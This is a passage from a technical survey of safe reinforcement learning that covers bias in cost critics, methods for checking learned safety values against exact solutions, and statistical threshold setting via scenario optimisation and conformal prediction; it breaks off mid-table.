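Two critics reduce the bias but don't remove it, even if their errors are independent. Gao and colleagues found the same when they added a second cost critic to PID Lagrangian in two navigation tasks. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, though the table suggests that some would remain even without correlation.

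Shared errors are a problem for every ensemble, because the standard deviation measures only how much the critics disagree. If no critic has been trained on data that includes a cost, they may all predict zero, and then no value of k raises the estimate. Wu and colleagues found that the raised estimate was too high early in training for a simulated hopping robot, but not in a navigation task with rare costs.

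A larger k can reduce reward because the agent avoids actions that are safe but unfamiliar. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a larger k generally lowered the constraint cost, but too large a k limited the reward. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and in two of the navigation tasks the policy never learned to satisfy its constraint. The number of critics mattered less, although the hardest task benefited from more critics.

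To recover some of the reward, Wu and colleagues change the penalty weight from λ to

max( 0, λ + c × (estimated cost − limit) )

With λ = 2 and c = 0.5, an estimate 4 above the limit immediately raises the weight to 4, and an estimate 2 below the limit lowers it to 1. The policy then oscillates less around the limit and collects more data in one region. The critics' estimates grow closer together there, which shrinks the added safety margin and lets the policy move closer to the true limit. The combined algorithm, CAL, had far fewer violations during training than the raised estimates alone, even with a much larger k. It matched the rewards of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. Setting c too high slowed the growth in reward, while setting it to 0 caused severe oscillations.

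CAL's caution did not lower its reward in a four-week test on a real advertising platform, where the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. The bidding policy could change only once a week. In the last two weeks, CAL missed the target in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other algorithms. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them.

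### Extra cost near past failures

Gao and colleagues raise the cost only near states where the agent has already incurred one. Their method, MICE, works as follows:

1. Store the states with a positive cost from the previous round of training.
2. For each new state, find the ten nearest stored states and give each a similarity of 0.001/(distance² + 0.001).
3. Add up the similarities and take the square root. Ten stored states at a distance of 0.1 give √(10 × 0.091) = 0.95.
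4. Rescale this number, multiply it by a weight β, and add it to the cost from which the critic learns.
5. Raise β if the critic's estimates are below the costs of recent episodes, and lower it if they are above.

The estimates rose well above those of the uncorrected critics, and the bias approached zero. On four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, MICE stayed below its cost limit throughout training. Its reward was similar to that of the algorithms it extends, except where those got more reward by exceeding the limit. To check that the memory mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3, so raising every estimate by the same amount cannot replace an increase that depends on where the danger is.

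The proof that the critic converges to the correct values is weaker support than the experiments. It assumes a table in which every entry gets unlimited updates. It also relies on scaling β by γⁿ at the nth update, a factor that is below 1% after 500 updates when γ = 0.99. The extra cost therefore fades, and the proof doesn't show that a neural network's bias won't return afterwards. The memory also gives no warning of hazards the agent hasn't yet encountered.

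### Quantile and tail-risk critics

A quantile critic predicts the distribution of future costs instead of only the mean. Li and colleagues pool the quantiles from several critics, sort them, discard the lowest few and average the rest. Suppose two critics predict the quantiles 0, 0, 0, 2, 8 and 0, 0, 1, 3, 10. The average of all ten is 2.4, and discarding the lowest two raises it to 3. Discarding more quantiles raises the estimate further, but it has no effect if all ten are zero.

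On running tasks with frequent costs, Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q, quickly reached test costs near zero and high rewards. On navigation tasks, they switched the truncation off, because discarding too many quantiles can hinder learning when both rewards and costs are rare, and instead averaged over the upper part of the distribution. The bias then converged to zero during training, while the other off-policy algorithms were either too cautious or unstable. Different exploration strategies made little difference on these tasks, and they conclude that underestimated cost is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

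They also trained driving policies in simulated traffic. The table gives collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test runs. A timeout means the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds. SACLag is a Lagrangian baseline. ORAC and COX-Q used the same type of quantile critic here but explored differently.

| Scenario | SACLag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking, collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
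| Overtaking, timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection, collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection, timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction, collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction, timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

The algorithms with quantile critics had fewer collisions in all three scenarios, but Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, so some of the differences may be luck. ORAC had few collisions in overtaking, but it failed to finish 44% of the runs. COX-Q avoided that problem but still far exceeded its cost limit of 0.01. Each collision or departure from the road has a cost of 10, so COX-Q's 14 at the intersection gave an average cost of 0.07, and its 103 in overtaking gave 0.5.

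A tail-risk critic estimates cost from only the worst outcomes, for example as the average over the worst 10% of episodes. If 90 episodes cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each, the mean is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25, but the average of the worst 10% is 100. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that if the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles is δ, the error in the average of the worst share ε is at most δ/√ε. With δ = 1, this bound is 3.2 for the worst 10% and 10 for the worst 1%. Focusing on rarer disasters can therefore make the estimates noisier, which makes the policy more likely to select actions whose cost is underestimated. The tail average usually offsets this because it is higher than the mean.

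Keswani and colleagues also keep the critic's errors from affecting the multiplier. They set it from the measured costs of recent episodes and use the critic only to choose between actions. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the policy can still choose badly, but the error can no longer lower the penalty while the agent is violating its constraint.

Keswani and colleagues' algorithm had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 benchmark tasks. On a four-legged running task with a cost limit of 25, it had a cost of 3.6 and a return of 3,104, both better than those of the five other algorithms. For comparison, an off-policy version of PID Lagrangian had a cost of 40 and a return of 2,948. We can't attribute the high return to the tail-risk critic, because they also added noise to the training of the reward critics. When they added the same noise to the cost critic, its tail estimates became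 inaccurate and the policy violated its constraint.

### Unfamiliar actions in recorded data

Underestimates of danger last longer when the agent learns only from recordings, because it never tries the actions that look safe. Designers therefore raise the critic's estimates of danger for actions that the recordings don't cover.

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) score each recorded state and action by the worst discounted cost over the steps that follow. A generative model trained on the recordings generates more actions, some of which are deliberately altered, and a classifier identifies those that are unsafe or unlike the data. For these actions, training raises the cost estimate and lowers the reward estimate. They report competitive results overall on a standard benchmark, with a particular advantage in safety.

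Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, combine a pessimistic cost critic with a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the recordings. They prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the old one's by at most

(c_max + γA)·√(2κ) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the highest cost of a single step, κ limits how far the two policies differ (measured by KL divergence), and A is the largest average cost advantage of the old policy's actions under the new policy. The paper treats the bound as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the bound is too loose for that. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and A = 0, it allows an extra cost of 1,414, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. To limit the extra cost to 1, κ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is so small that the policy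 could hardly improve. In the paper's experiments, however, the policies met their cost limits and earned more reward than those of other methods.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions reduces reward whenever some of those actions are safe. For example, an agent that learns from recordings of cautious drivers will rate safe overtaking as dangerous if nobody in the recordings overtook.

### Learning without a critic

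Adding up the actual costs of complete episodes, instead of using a critic, also avoids critic bias. Wagner and colleagues compared both approaches within SB-TRPO, their on-policy algorithm for tasks that allow no violations. Each update must achieve at least a set fraction, called the safety bias, of the largest cost reduction available through a small policy change. Each pair in the table gives the reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, and then the share of episodes without violations.

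| Version | Safety bias | Car, reach goal | Point robot, reach goal | Car, drive in circle | Swimmer, speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode sums | 0.75 | 1.4 / 66% | 1.6 / 68% | 7.5 / 99% | 48 / 98% |
| Critic | 0.75 | 5.9 / 40% | 5.0 / 51% | 10.2 / 96% | 0.7 / 100% |
| Critic | 0.8 | 2.3 / 62% | 1.7 / 69% | 8.0 / 99% | 18 / 98% |

At the same safety bias, the version with a critic earned more reward but was less safe in three of the four tasks, while the swimmer task showed the opposite pattern. A critic that underestimated cost would produce the pattern in the other three, but Wagner and colleagues didn't measure the cost critic's bias, and the reward estimates changed too. Raising the safety bias to 0.8 made the two versions' results similar, except for the swimmer's reward, which varied greatly between runs. The critic therefore had no clear benefit, and updates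 with it took 31 times as long.

Even without a critic, SB-TRPO violated its constraint in about a third of the episodes in both goal tasks. Its average cost of 18 was higher than CPO's 9.3 and 13, although CPO's policies earned negative rewards. Wagner and colleagues blame rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect every method. Their result qualifies Li and colleagues' conclusion about the main bottleneck, since correcting the critic's bias would not remove these other sources of error.

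The comparison favours episode sums because simulated experience is easy to collect. Each update used 20,000 new steps and training took 20 million, which would take a real robot 23 days at ten steps per second. A critic is more useful when experience is hard to collect, because it lets an off-policy algorithm reuse old data. Learning from recordings also requires a critic, since the recorded episode sums describe the policy that produced them and not the one being trained. A safety filter needs a critic even when data are plentiful, because it has to judge an action before its consequences are known. The filter's threshold must allow for the critic's errors.

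## Comparing the approximation with exact values

The episode averages in the previous section measure a critic's bias under the current policy, but designers can't use them to determine whether a better policy would have avoided a failure. For that they need a reference solution, which requires a problem small enough to solve exactly. They can then train the same kind of approximation on this problem that they plan to use on the large one.

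### A small problem with the same difficulty

The usual test problem is what control engineers call a double integrator, a system with a position, a speed and a limited acceleration, such as the braking car. Its exact values can be calculated from a formula, but a test on it can miss the errors that matter most in a larger problem. In the countdown example, the 2019 equation with γ = 0.99 correctly labels doomed states fewer than 14 steps from failure, but labels the state 14 steps away as safe. A test problem in which every doomed state fails within ten steps would not reveal this error.

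The test should therefore have at least as many steps between the point of no return and the failure as the large problem. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, which is 25 steps at ten decisions per second and 125 steps at fifty. A test with a coarser time step makes the equation look better than it is.

The test should also include hard choices. A car that faces a single wall should brake whenever it is in danger, so this case barely tests whether the approximation ranks actions correctly. Adding a second obstacle that the car can hit while avoiding the first tests the ranking better. A test with few variables can still be difficult, as DeepReach's failure on the vertical drone showed.

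### A reference finer than the error

Comparing a network with a grid solution can't reveal network errors smaller than the grid's own error. To estimate the grid's error, a designer can solve the problem again with half the spacing. When the error is proportional to the spacing, this halves the error, so the difference between the two solutions equals the error that remains in the finer one. If the two solutions differ by 0.05, the designer can't use them to show that a network is accurate to 0.02.

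The safe and doomed labels need a separate check. A state that is safe on one grid and doomed on the other is undecided. If 2% of states are undecided, a network that appears to mislabel 1% of states may actually mislabel none, or it may mislabel more than 1%.

The reference must also solve the same problem as the approximation, with the same time step, actions and horizon. The edges of the grid can cause a less obvious mismatch. *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) compared a network with a semi-Lagrangian solution for a double integrator that had to nearly stop close to position 0. The grid covered positions and speeds from −2.5 to 2.5, and the solver moved any point outside the grid back to its edge. With acceleration limited to 1, an object at position 2 moving outwards at speed 2 can't stop before position 4, but the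 solver treats it as if it never got past 2.5.

About a fifth of the states on this grid can reach the target only by leaving the grid first. This has little effect on the values here, because discounting brings them close to zero that far from the target. In an avoidance problem with a wall at position 3, the same shortcut would make states that cannot avoid the wall look safe, since no simulated path could reach it.

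### Settings and repeated runs

The test is most informative if it uses the network, discount factor, learning rate, number of updates and data collection method planned for the large problem. Researchers often run small tests under easier conditions. Solanki and colleagues drew training states evenly from the whole region and simulated every action from each, whereas an agent that learns from experience mostly sees the states its own policy visits. El-Hajj and colleagues trained on sampled states in a similar way. They note that their procedure is closer to approximate dynamic programming than to reinforcement learning, because it computes its targets from known dynamics.

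Tuning can also make the test easier. Between their two test problems, El-Hajj and colleagues doubled the width of the network's hidden layers, changed the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000287, and changed a frequency in the sine activation from 10 to 25.984. Such uneven values suggest an automatic search. If a search scores its candidates against the reference solution, the result shows how well the method works when such a solution is available, and the large problem has none.

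The same difficulty arises with random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, trained danger critics for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The results of one method varied a lot across ten seeds, and its best run found 77.7% of the true safe set. They suggest training with several seeds and keeping the best result. But without a reference solution, nobody can tell which run found the most safe states or which has the fewest false-safe states.

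A designer should therefore report both the average and the worst run, and repeat training enough times that a bad run is likely to show up. If one run in ten produces a dangerous critic, the chance of seeing none is 59% with five runs and 12% with twenty.

### Measures for values, labels and runs

The mean and maximum error measure how far the approximate values are from the exact ones, but they don't count wrong labels. The rates that count wrong labels depend on the denominator. Suppose a test covers 9,000 safe states and 1,000 doomed ones, and the approximation labels 8,500 of the safe states and 100 of the doomed ones as safe.

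| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-safe rate, as a share of doomed states | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| False-safe share of accepted states | 100 / 8,600 | 1.2% |
| False-safe share of all states | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| False-unsafe rate, as a share of safe states | 500 / 9,000 | 5.6% |
| Overlap of the two safe sets | 8,500 / 9,100 | 93.4% |

The share of all states is the least useful of the three false-safe figures, because adding obviously safe states lowers it. Those states do not affect the share of doomed states, but a test region with many obviously doomed states lowers that figure.

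The overlap is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It treats both kinds of error almost equally. If the approximation accepted 500 doomed states and rejected only 100 safe ones, the overlap would rise slightly, to 93.7%, even though the approximation would accept five times as many doomed states.

Labels can't test the agent's choice of actions, so a designer also runs the policy from accepted states and counts how many runs end in failure. Every run from a doomed state must fail if it lasts long enough, so at least 1.2% of runs in this example should fail when the starting states are chosen at random. If 4% fail, the other 2.8 percentage points come from safe states in which the agent chose a wrong action.

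Each of these figures should also be broken down by region. Useful regions are the states close to the true boundary, the doomed states grouped by the number of steps left before failure, and the states that the task policy visits most. A false-safe rate of 1% may be an average of 0% for states within ten steps of failure and 50% for states more than forty steps from it, and the designer would learn only from the second number that the discount factor is too low.

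### Equal averages with different labels

A six-state example shows how an average can mislead. The states' exact values are 3, 1, 0.2, −0.2, −1 and −3, so the first three are safe. Each row of the table describes an approximation that matches these values except for the stated change.

| Change | Mean squared error | Maximum error | False-safe states | False-unsafe states | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
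| 3 becomes 3.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.2 becomes 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.2 becomes −0.4 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 becomes 4.5 and −3 becomes −4.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first three approximations have the same mean squared error and maximum error, but only the second would let an agent enter a state it can't escape. The fourth labels every state correctly, even though its mean squared error is more than twelve times as large. The third scores worse than the second on overlap, although its only labeling error is rejecting a safe state.

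The highest score among the doomed states shows which approximation is dangerous. It is 0.4 in the second row and below zero in the others. In the second row, a threshold just above 0.4 removes the false-safe state but also rejects the safe state with a value of 0.2.

### Error from the equation and error from the network

When a network has learned an altered equation, comparing it with the exact values mixes two errors. Solving the altered equation exactly, on the same small problem, separates them. If V is the true safety value, V_γ the exact solution of the altered equation and V̂ the network's estimate, then

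V̂ − V = (V̂ − V_γ) + (V_γ − V)

The first bracket is the network's error and the second is the equation's. In the countdown with γ = 0.99, the state with margin 13 has a true value of −1, and the exact solution of the 2019 equation is 0.01. Two networks might estimate it as follows:

| Estimate | Total error | Network's error | Equation's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | +1.11 | +0.10 | +1.01 |
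| −0.90 | +0.10 | −0.91 | +1.01 |

Longer training barely helps the first network, since almost all of its error comes from the equation. The second network looks accurate only because its two errors nearly cancel. If further training succeeds, its estimate will rise from −0.90 to 0.01, and a state it now correctly labels unsafe will become false-safe.

The direction of an error can also identify its source. The exact solution of the 2019 equation never underestimates safety, so any false-unsafe state must come from learning or from the grid. For tasks in which the agent must also reach a target, the corresponding equation errs in the opposite direction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a point that rises at a constant speed and can only drift left or right or go straight up. The point must reach a target box without touching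 three obstacles or leaving the area, and the boundary of the true set has a formula. The discounted sets lie inside this boundary, so discounting cannot be the cause if a network trained on this equation classifies a state outside the true set as inside it.

Solanki and colleagues tested their equation before testing a network. In their formulation, the agent collects a negative cost while inside the target and zero cost elsewhere, so the total is negative exactly when the agent can reach the target. They solved this equation and the standard one without discounting, both on a 501 by 501 grid. Every value inside the standard boundary was negative, as the theory requires. The exact running-cost value is zero outside that boundary, so they could not extract a boundary from their solution and drew the standard boundary over it.

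A third test separates two possible causes of the network's error, its limited size and the training loop. The designer fits the same network to the table of V_γ instead of letting it learn from its own estimates. If this version is accurate and the ordinary one isn't, the network is large enough and the training loop causes the error. Nobody can yet rule out such a training error in advance for the equation with the discount inside the minimum. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge, but they leave open whether the updates still converge when each is followed by fitting. The convergence proof depends on the largest error shrinking, and a fit that reduces the average error can increase the largest one.

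### Measured errors on small problems

Fisac and colleagues checked their equation against formulas and numerical solutions. Later studies described in more detail how a learned safe set can differ from the true one.

Huh and Yang learned danger values for a double integrator whose acceleration was sometimes disturbed at random. A state counted as safe if its danger value was at most 0.2. They divided the states and actions into a finite table and computed the reference by dynamic programming on the same table. The reference is therefore correct for the discretised problem, but not necessarily for continuous motion.

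The experiment compared plain Q-learning with two methods that change the policy only in ways that should keep known safe states safe. One of these also deliberately explores near the edge of the known safe set. After 100 million steps, averaged over 20 seeds, the exploring method had found 44% of the true safe set and plain Q-learning 34%. Both therefore still misclassified more than half of the safe states as unsafe, even though the problem had only two state variables and no neural network was used. This is probably mainly because the starting table gave every state a danger of nearly 1, so a state counted as unsafe until the agent had shown otherwise.

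This cautious start did not prevent false-safe states. In Huh and Yang's maps of each method's best run, the exploring method had the most false-safe states, but their share of the accepted set was only 5% higher than with plain Q-learning. Huh and Yang attribute these errors to Q-learning in general and expect almost none with a suitable learning rate and γ close to 1. Discounting is a plausible cause, since with γ = 0.99 a danger of 0.21 twenty steps ahead shrinks to 0.17, below the limit of 0.2. An exact solution with the same γ would show how many false-safe states come from the discount alone.

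This was not visible in the training results, where every agent kept at least the required 80% of episodes safe. Huh and Yang caution that each episode ended after 200 steps, which left less time to fail, so longer episodes might have been less safe.

On the robot arm, with neural networks and ten seeds, the average share of false-safe states was 4.10% for the exploring method, 5.22% for the method without extra exploration and 7.30% for the baseline. These are shares of all states, so if 60% of the states were safe, 4.10% would be about 10% of the doomed ones. Training each network on the lower of two danger estimates, to keep the critic from exaggerating the danger, may have raised all three figures. The previous section described the opposite remedy for optimistic cost critics, which is to use the higher of two estimates.

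Solanki and colleagues give the clearest measurement of network error alone, because their network and their reference used the same discount, time step and pair of actions. On a 201 by 201 grid, the mean absolute error was 0.0215 and the maximum was 0.1006. Their settings limit the magnitude of any value to 0.5, so the mean error is about 4% of that limit and the maximum is about 20%.

The reference values also contain some error. The solver stopped when no value changed by more than 10⁻⁶, so stopping early adds an error of at most 0.00002. The interpolation error is harder to judge because, with a grid spacing of 0.025 and a time step of 0.05, the theoretical bound is far too loose to confirm an accuracy of 0.02. A second run on a finer grid would be more convincing.

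Even with a perfect reference, these errors would make many labels uncertain. If the agent needs t time units to reach the target, the discounted value is at most 0.5e⁻ᵗ in size, which is smaller than the maximum error when t exceeds 1.6 and smaller than the mean error when t exceeds 3.1. The network can therefore give the wrong sign to states far from the target. Solanki and colleagues do not count such states. A count would cover only one kind of mistake, because in this problem the agent can reach the target from every state if it has unlimited time.

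El-Hajj and colleagues compared networks with both the discounted and the undiscounted solution, but they present the results as plots and describe the pointwise error only as small. Their first problem was again a double integrator that had to reach a target. By their published settings, the margin is

tanh( (squared distance from the target's centre − 0.25) / 10 )

where tanh is a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The margin is lowest at the centre, where it is −0.025. Since the agent can reach the target from everywhere, every exact value lies between −0.025 and 0. A network that returned zero for every state would never be off by more than 0.025, so a small error is weak evidence here unless one compares it with this range.

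The second problem has a boundary and is the better test. A car moves at speed 1, can turn by at most 1 radian per second, and has to avoid a circle of radius 0.5. El-Hajj and colleagues computed the undiscounted reference over a horizon long enough for its boundary to stop moving, and the network's boundary lined up well with the reference boundary. This supports their claim that discounting inside the minimum preserves the labels. They give no false-safe rate. Overall accuracy would not have been a good substitute, because a network that labeled every state safe would be right almost 99% of the time. Only about 1.2% of states in their test region are doomed, and two thirds of those are already inside the circle.

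The delays before failure in this problem are also short. A car heading straight for the circle can still turn away if it starts at least 0.62 from the edge. If it starts closer, it hits the circle within about a second, or ten updates, whatever it does. The test therefore doesn't show whether the network would detect a failure fifty or a hundred updates away, when values discounted this way are hardest to distinguish from zero.

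### From two variables to twenty

If a method fails on a well-chosen problem with two variables, it will probably fail on a larger one with the same difficulty. Success on the small problem is much weaker evidence that the method will work on the larger one, partly because small tests can cover the whole state space. El-Hajj and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps with 16,384 states each, or about 3.3 billion states. Spread evenly, that many states would form a grid with about 57,000 points per variable for two variables, but only about three per variable for twenty. A network can fill the gaps between points by generalising, but the small test hardly requires it to.

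Choosing the best action also gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. For the double integrator, Solanki and colleagues compared two actions at each state. In their problems with four and six state variables, they compared four and nine actions respectively. A robot with ten motors and two settings for each has 1,024 possible actions. In such cases, designers usually train a policy network to pick an action, which adds a source of error that the small test doesn't contain.

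Boundary errors can also affect a larger share of states as the number of variables grows. Ten braking cars, each with its own wall, form a problem with twenty variables and an exact formula:

V = min over i of (dᵢ − vᵢ²/2)

Suppose each car on its own is safe in 90% of its states, and 2% of its states have values between 0, the safety boundary, and 0.1. An error of 0.1 could mislabel those states, which are 2.2% of the car's safe states. With ten independent cars, all are safe in 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of states, and all have values above 0.1 in 0.88¹⁰ = 28%. The same error could mislabel the other 7% of states where all ten are safe, which is a fifth of the safe set.

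When a problem has too many variables to solve on a grid, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence. For their problems with four and six variables, Solanki and colleagues report that the training loss fell, as did the residual of the continuous-time equation, which they did not train on. They acknowledge that this does not replace a comparison on a full grid. The values can still have large errors when the residual falls, and losses are hard to compare between settings. When they raised the discount rate from 1 to 3 on the double integrator, the loss fell faster, but the largest possible value also shrank to a third, so the same relative error would produce only a ninth of the squared error. They warn that changing the rate also changes the objective.

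Simulation provides better evidence, but only successful runs are conclusive. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* uses large numbers of simulated runs for two systems with too many variables for a grid, one of which is a lunar lander. A run that reaches the target without a failure proves that its starting state belongs to the true set for the simulated dynamics, while a failed run means either that no policy could have succeeded from that state or that the learned policy made a mistake. Simulation can therefore find states from which the agent's own policy fails, but unlike an exact solution, it can't separate errors in the value from errors in the policy.

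The ten cars avoid this problem, and a designer can add them one at a time to see how quickly the false-safe rate grows with the number of variables. The 40-variable publisher-subscriber problem has a similar structure. Neither example shows what happens when many variables influence one another. If the cars had to share a limited amount of braking force, the formula would no longer hold, but a grid could still solve the two-car version, which has only four variables.

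## Setting a safety threshold when no exact values exist

Nobody has exact safety values for a rocket or a racing drone, but designers can usually simulate the vehicle. They run the learned policy from many starting states, compare the outcomes with the learned values, and use the disagreements to set the threshold. This gives a statistical guarantee about most accepted states. The guarantee depends on the policy and the simulator as well as the learned values.

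### What a simulated run can establish

From each starting state s, the learned safe policy acts until the end of the horizon T, and the designer records the worst margin along the way:

J(s) = min over t ≤ T of g(sₜ)

No policy can do better than the best one, so J(s) ≤ V(s), and again only a run without a failure is conclusive.

The runs test the score and the policy together. Suppose the braking car's scores, d − v²/2, are exact, but its policy uses only 80% of the available braking force. At speed 4 it needs 10 units of distance to stop instead of 8, so it hits the wall from a state with a score of almost 2. The threshold has to be 2 to exclude every such state at speeds up to 4, even though the scores are exact. At speed 1, the filter then requires a distance of 2.5, four times what even this policy needs.

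A high threshold is appropriate if the safety filter will fall back on the policy being tested. But the threshold is a poor measure of the value function's accuracy, and running the same policy more times cannot determine how many more states a better policy could keep safe.

### Raising the threshold until no run fails

Scenario optimisation replaces a requirement that must hold in infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample of them. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal used it in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* to correct DeepReach networks:

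1. Draw N random states from those that score above the current threshold. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Run the learned policy from each one.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest score among the failed starting states, and draw a new batch.
4. Stop when a whole batch produces no failure.

This usually took three or four batches. In one demonstration, a network that steered a car around a circle of radius 0.25 was trained for 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. The correction raised the network's threshold to 0.37. In the slices compared with a grid solution, the corrected filter rejected every state from which the car could not avoid the circle. Of a million new runs from accepted states, about three failed.

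A fully trained network for the same car was slightly pessimistic, so it needed a threshold of −0.0016, which enlarged its safe set. But the correction removed 10% of the learned safe set when the car had to reach the circle instead of avoiding it, and 26% for three cars avoiding one another, a problem with nine state variables. With a corrected network for a six-variable rocket landing problem, about five in a million new runs failed.

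When errors cluster, a single threshold rejects more safe states than necessary. The undertrained network made most of its mistakes at headings near 180 degrees, but the correction rejected states at every heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second network to predict how badly a run would go, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and computed a threshold for each group. This enlarged the recovered safe set by 35%.

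### How many runs are enough

Suppose at least 0.1% of the accepted states lead to failure. A run from a randomly chosen accepted state then survives with a probability of at most 0.999, and N independent runs all survive with a probability of at most 0.999ᴺ. For N = 13,809, this bound is one in a million. If 13,809 runs produce no failure, either fewer than 0.1% of the accepted states lead to failure or an event with a probability of at most one in a million has occurred.

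In general, ruling out a violation rate of ε or more, with a chance β of being misled, takes

N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/β)/ε

| Violation rate to rule out | Runs for a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misled | Runs for 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 69,075 | 138,149 |

Making the chance of being misled a thousand times smaller only doubles the number of runs, whereas a tenfold lower violation rate requires ten times as many. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, although each run may take longer to simulate in a larger system.

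Lin and Bansal used a more conservative formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1). With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, it gives 75,683 runs, about twice the 36,823 that the direct calculation requires. Part of that surplus is useful because each new batch is another chance to pass by luck, and after four batches the probability of being misled can be as high as 4β. A designer who tries ten thresholds on one set of runs and keeps the most favourable faces the same problem, and should divide β by ten beforehand.

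### Allowing a few failures

The zero-failure rule penalises thorough testing. A larger batch is more likely to include a rare failure with a high score, and that one run raises the threshold for every state. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead keep the threshold, count the failures k, and weaken the guarantee accordingly. They choose ε so that

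Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs if the true rate is ε. When k = 0, it reduces to the calculation above. With 13,809 runs and β set to one in a million, one failure raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.12%, and ten failures raise it to about 0.25%.

For the three cars, relaxing the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% safe increased the accepted share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81. The accepted region is about 45% larger, but the permitted violation rate is 26 times as high. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a collision would be.

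Conformal prediction leads to the same formula from a different starting point. It measures the error in each of a set of calibration cases and uses a high quantile of those errors as a bound on the next one. With 99 calibration errors, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true probability varies between sets of 99 with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which is why the safety calculations include β.

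Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, the most common form of conformal prediction, is a special case of scenario optimisation in which there is one unknown number and the designer discards the k worst samples. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) establish links in both directions in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the comparison to general design methods that discard samples, and describes this contribution as mainly interpretive. Both methods give the same guarantee when used to set a threshold.

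Improving the score can also recover lost volume. Lin and Bansal retrained their networks to predict J, using simulated runs and weighting optimistic errors a thousand times as heavily as pessimistic ones. The next table shows the share of the state space they could accept at a guaranteed safety level of 99.99%.

| System | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
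| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the original scores ranked the states so badly that no threshold met the target, although the policy succeeded from many of those states.

Excluding a region where the filter is known to be weak can also help. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests a filter for a car that has to infer whether a person crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and where that person is heading. The system has 18 variables, including the car's beliefs. At a threshold of 0.1, 438 of 20,000 runs failed, which certifies a safety level of 97.34% with β = 10⁻⁵. In 338 of those failures, the car had also misjudged what the person might do. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7%. Keeping it at 0.1 and excluding starts where a classifier predicted that the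 car would misjudge the person left 107 failures and a certified level of 99.21%.

### Calibrating the score itself

These methods certify a set of starting states. A designer can also calibrate the score that the filter checks at every step. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, do this in two phases:

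1. Run the safe policy from 10,000 calibration states, and measure how far each score exceeds the value the policy achieves. Take a high quantile q of these excesses, and let the filter approve an action only if the score of the next state is above q.
2. Run the complete system, including the task policy and the filter, from new starting states. Count the failures and apply the formula above.

The second phase is necessary because the first can miss failed runs that have a positive discounted value. The first phase computes the achieved value with the discounted 2019 equation instead of using the worst margin itself. On the countdown with γ = 0.99, a run from margin 14 ends in failure, but its discounted value is +0.15. A network that predicts +0.15 has an excess of zero, so calibration does not correct the mistake. The second phase would count this run as a failure because it checks whether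 the agent entered the failure set.

They tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic. The system had ten state variables. They trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, and set q to the 94% quantile:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | No filter |
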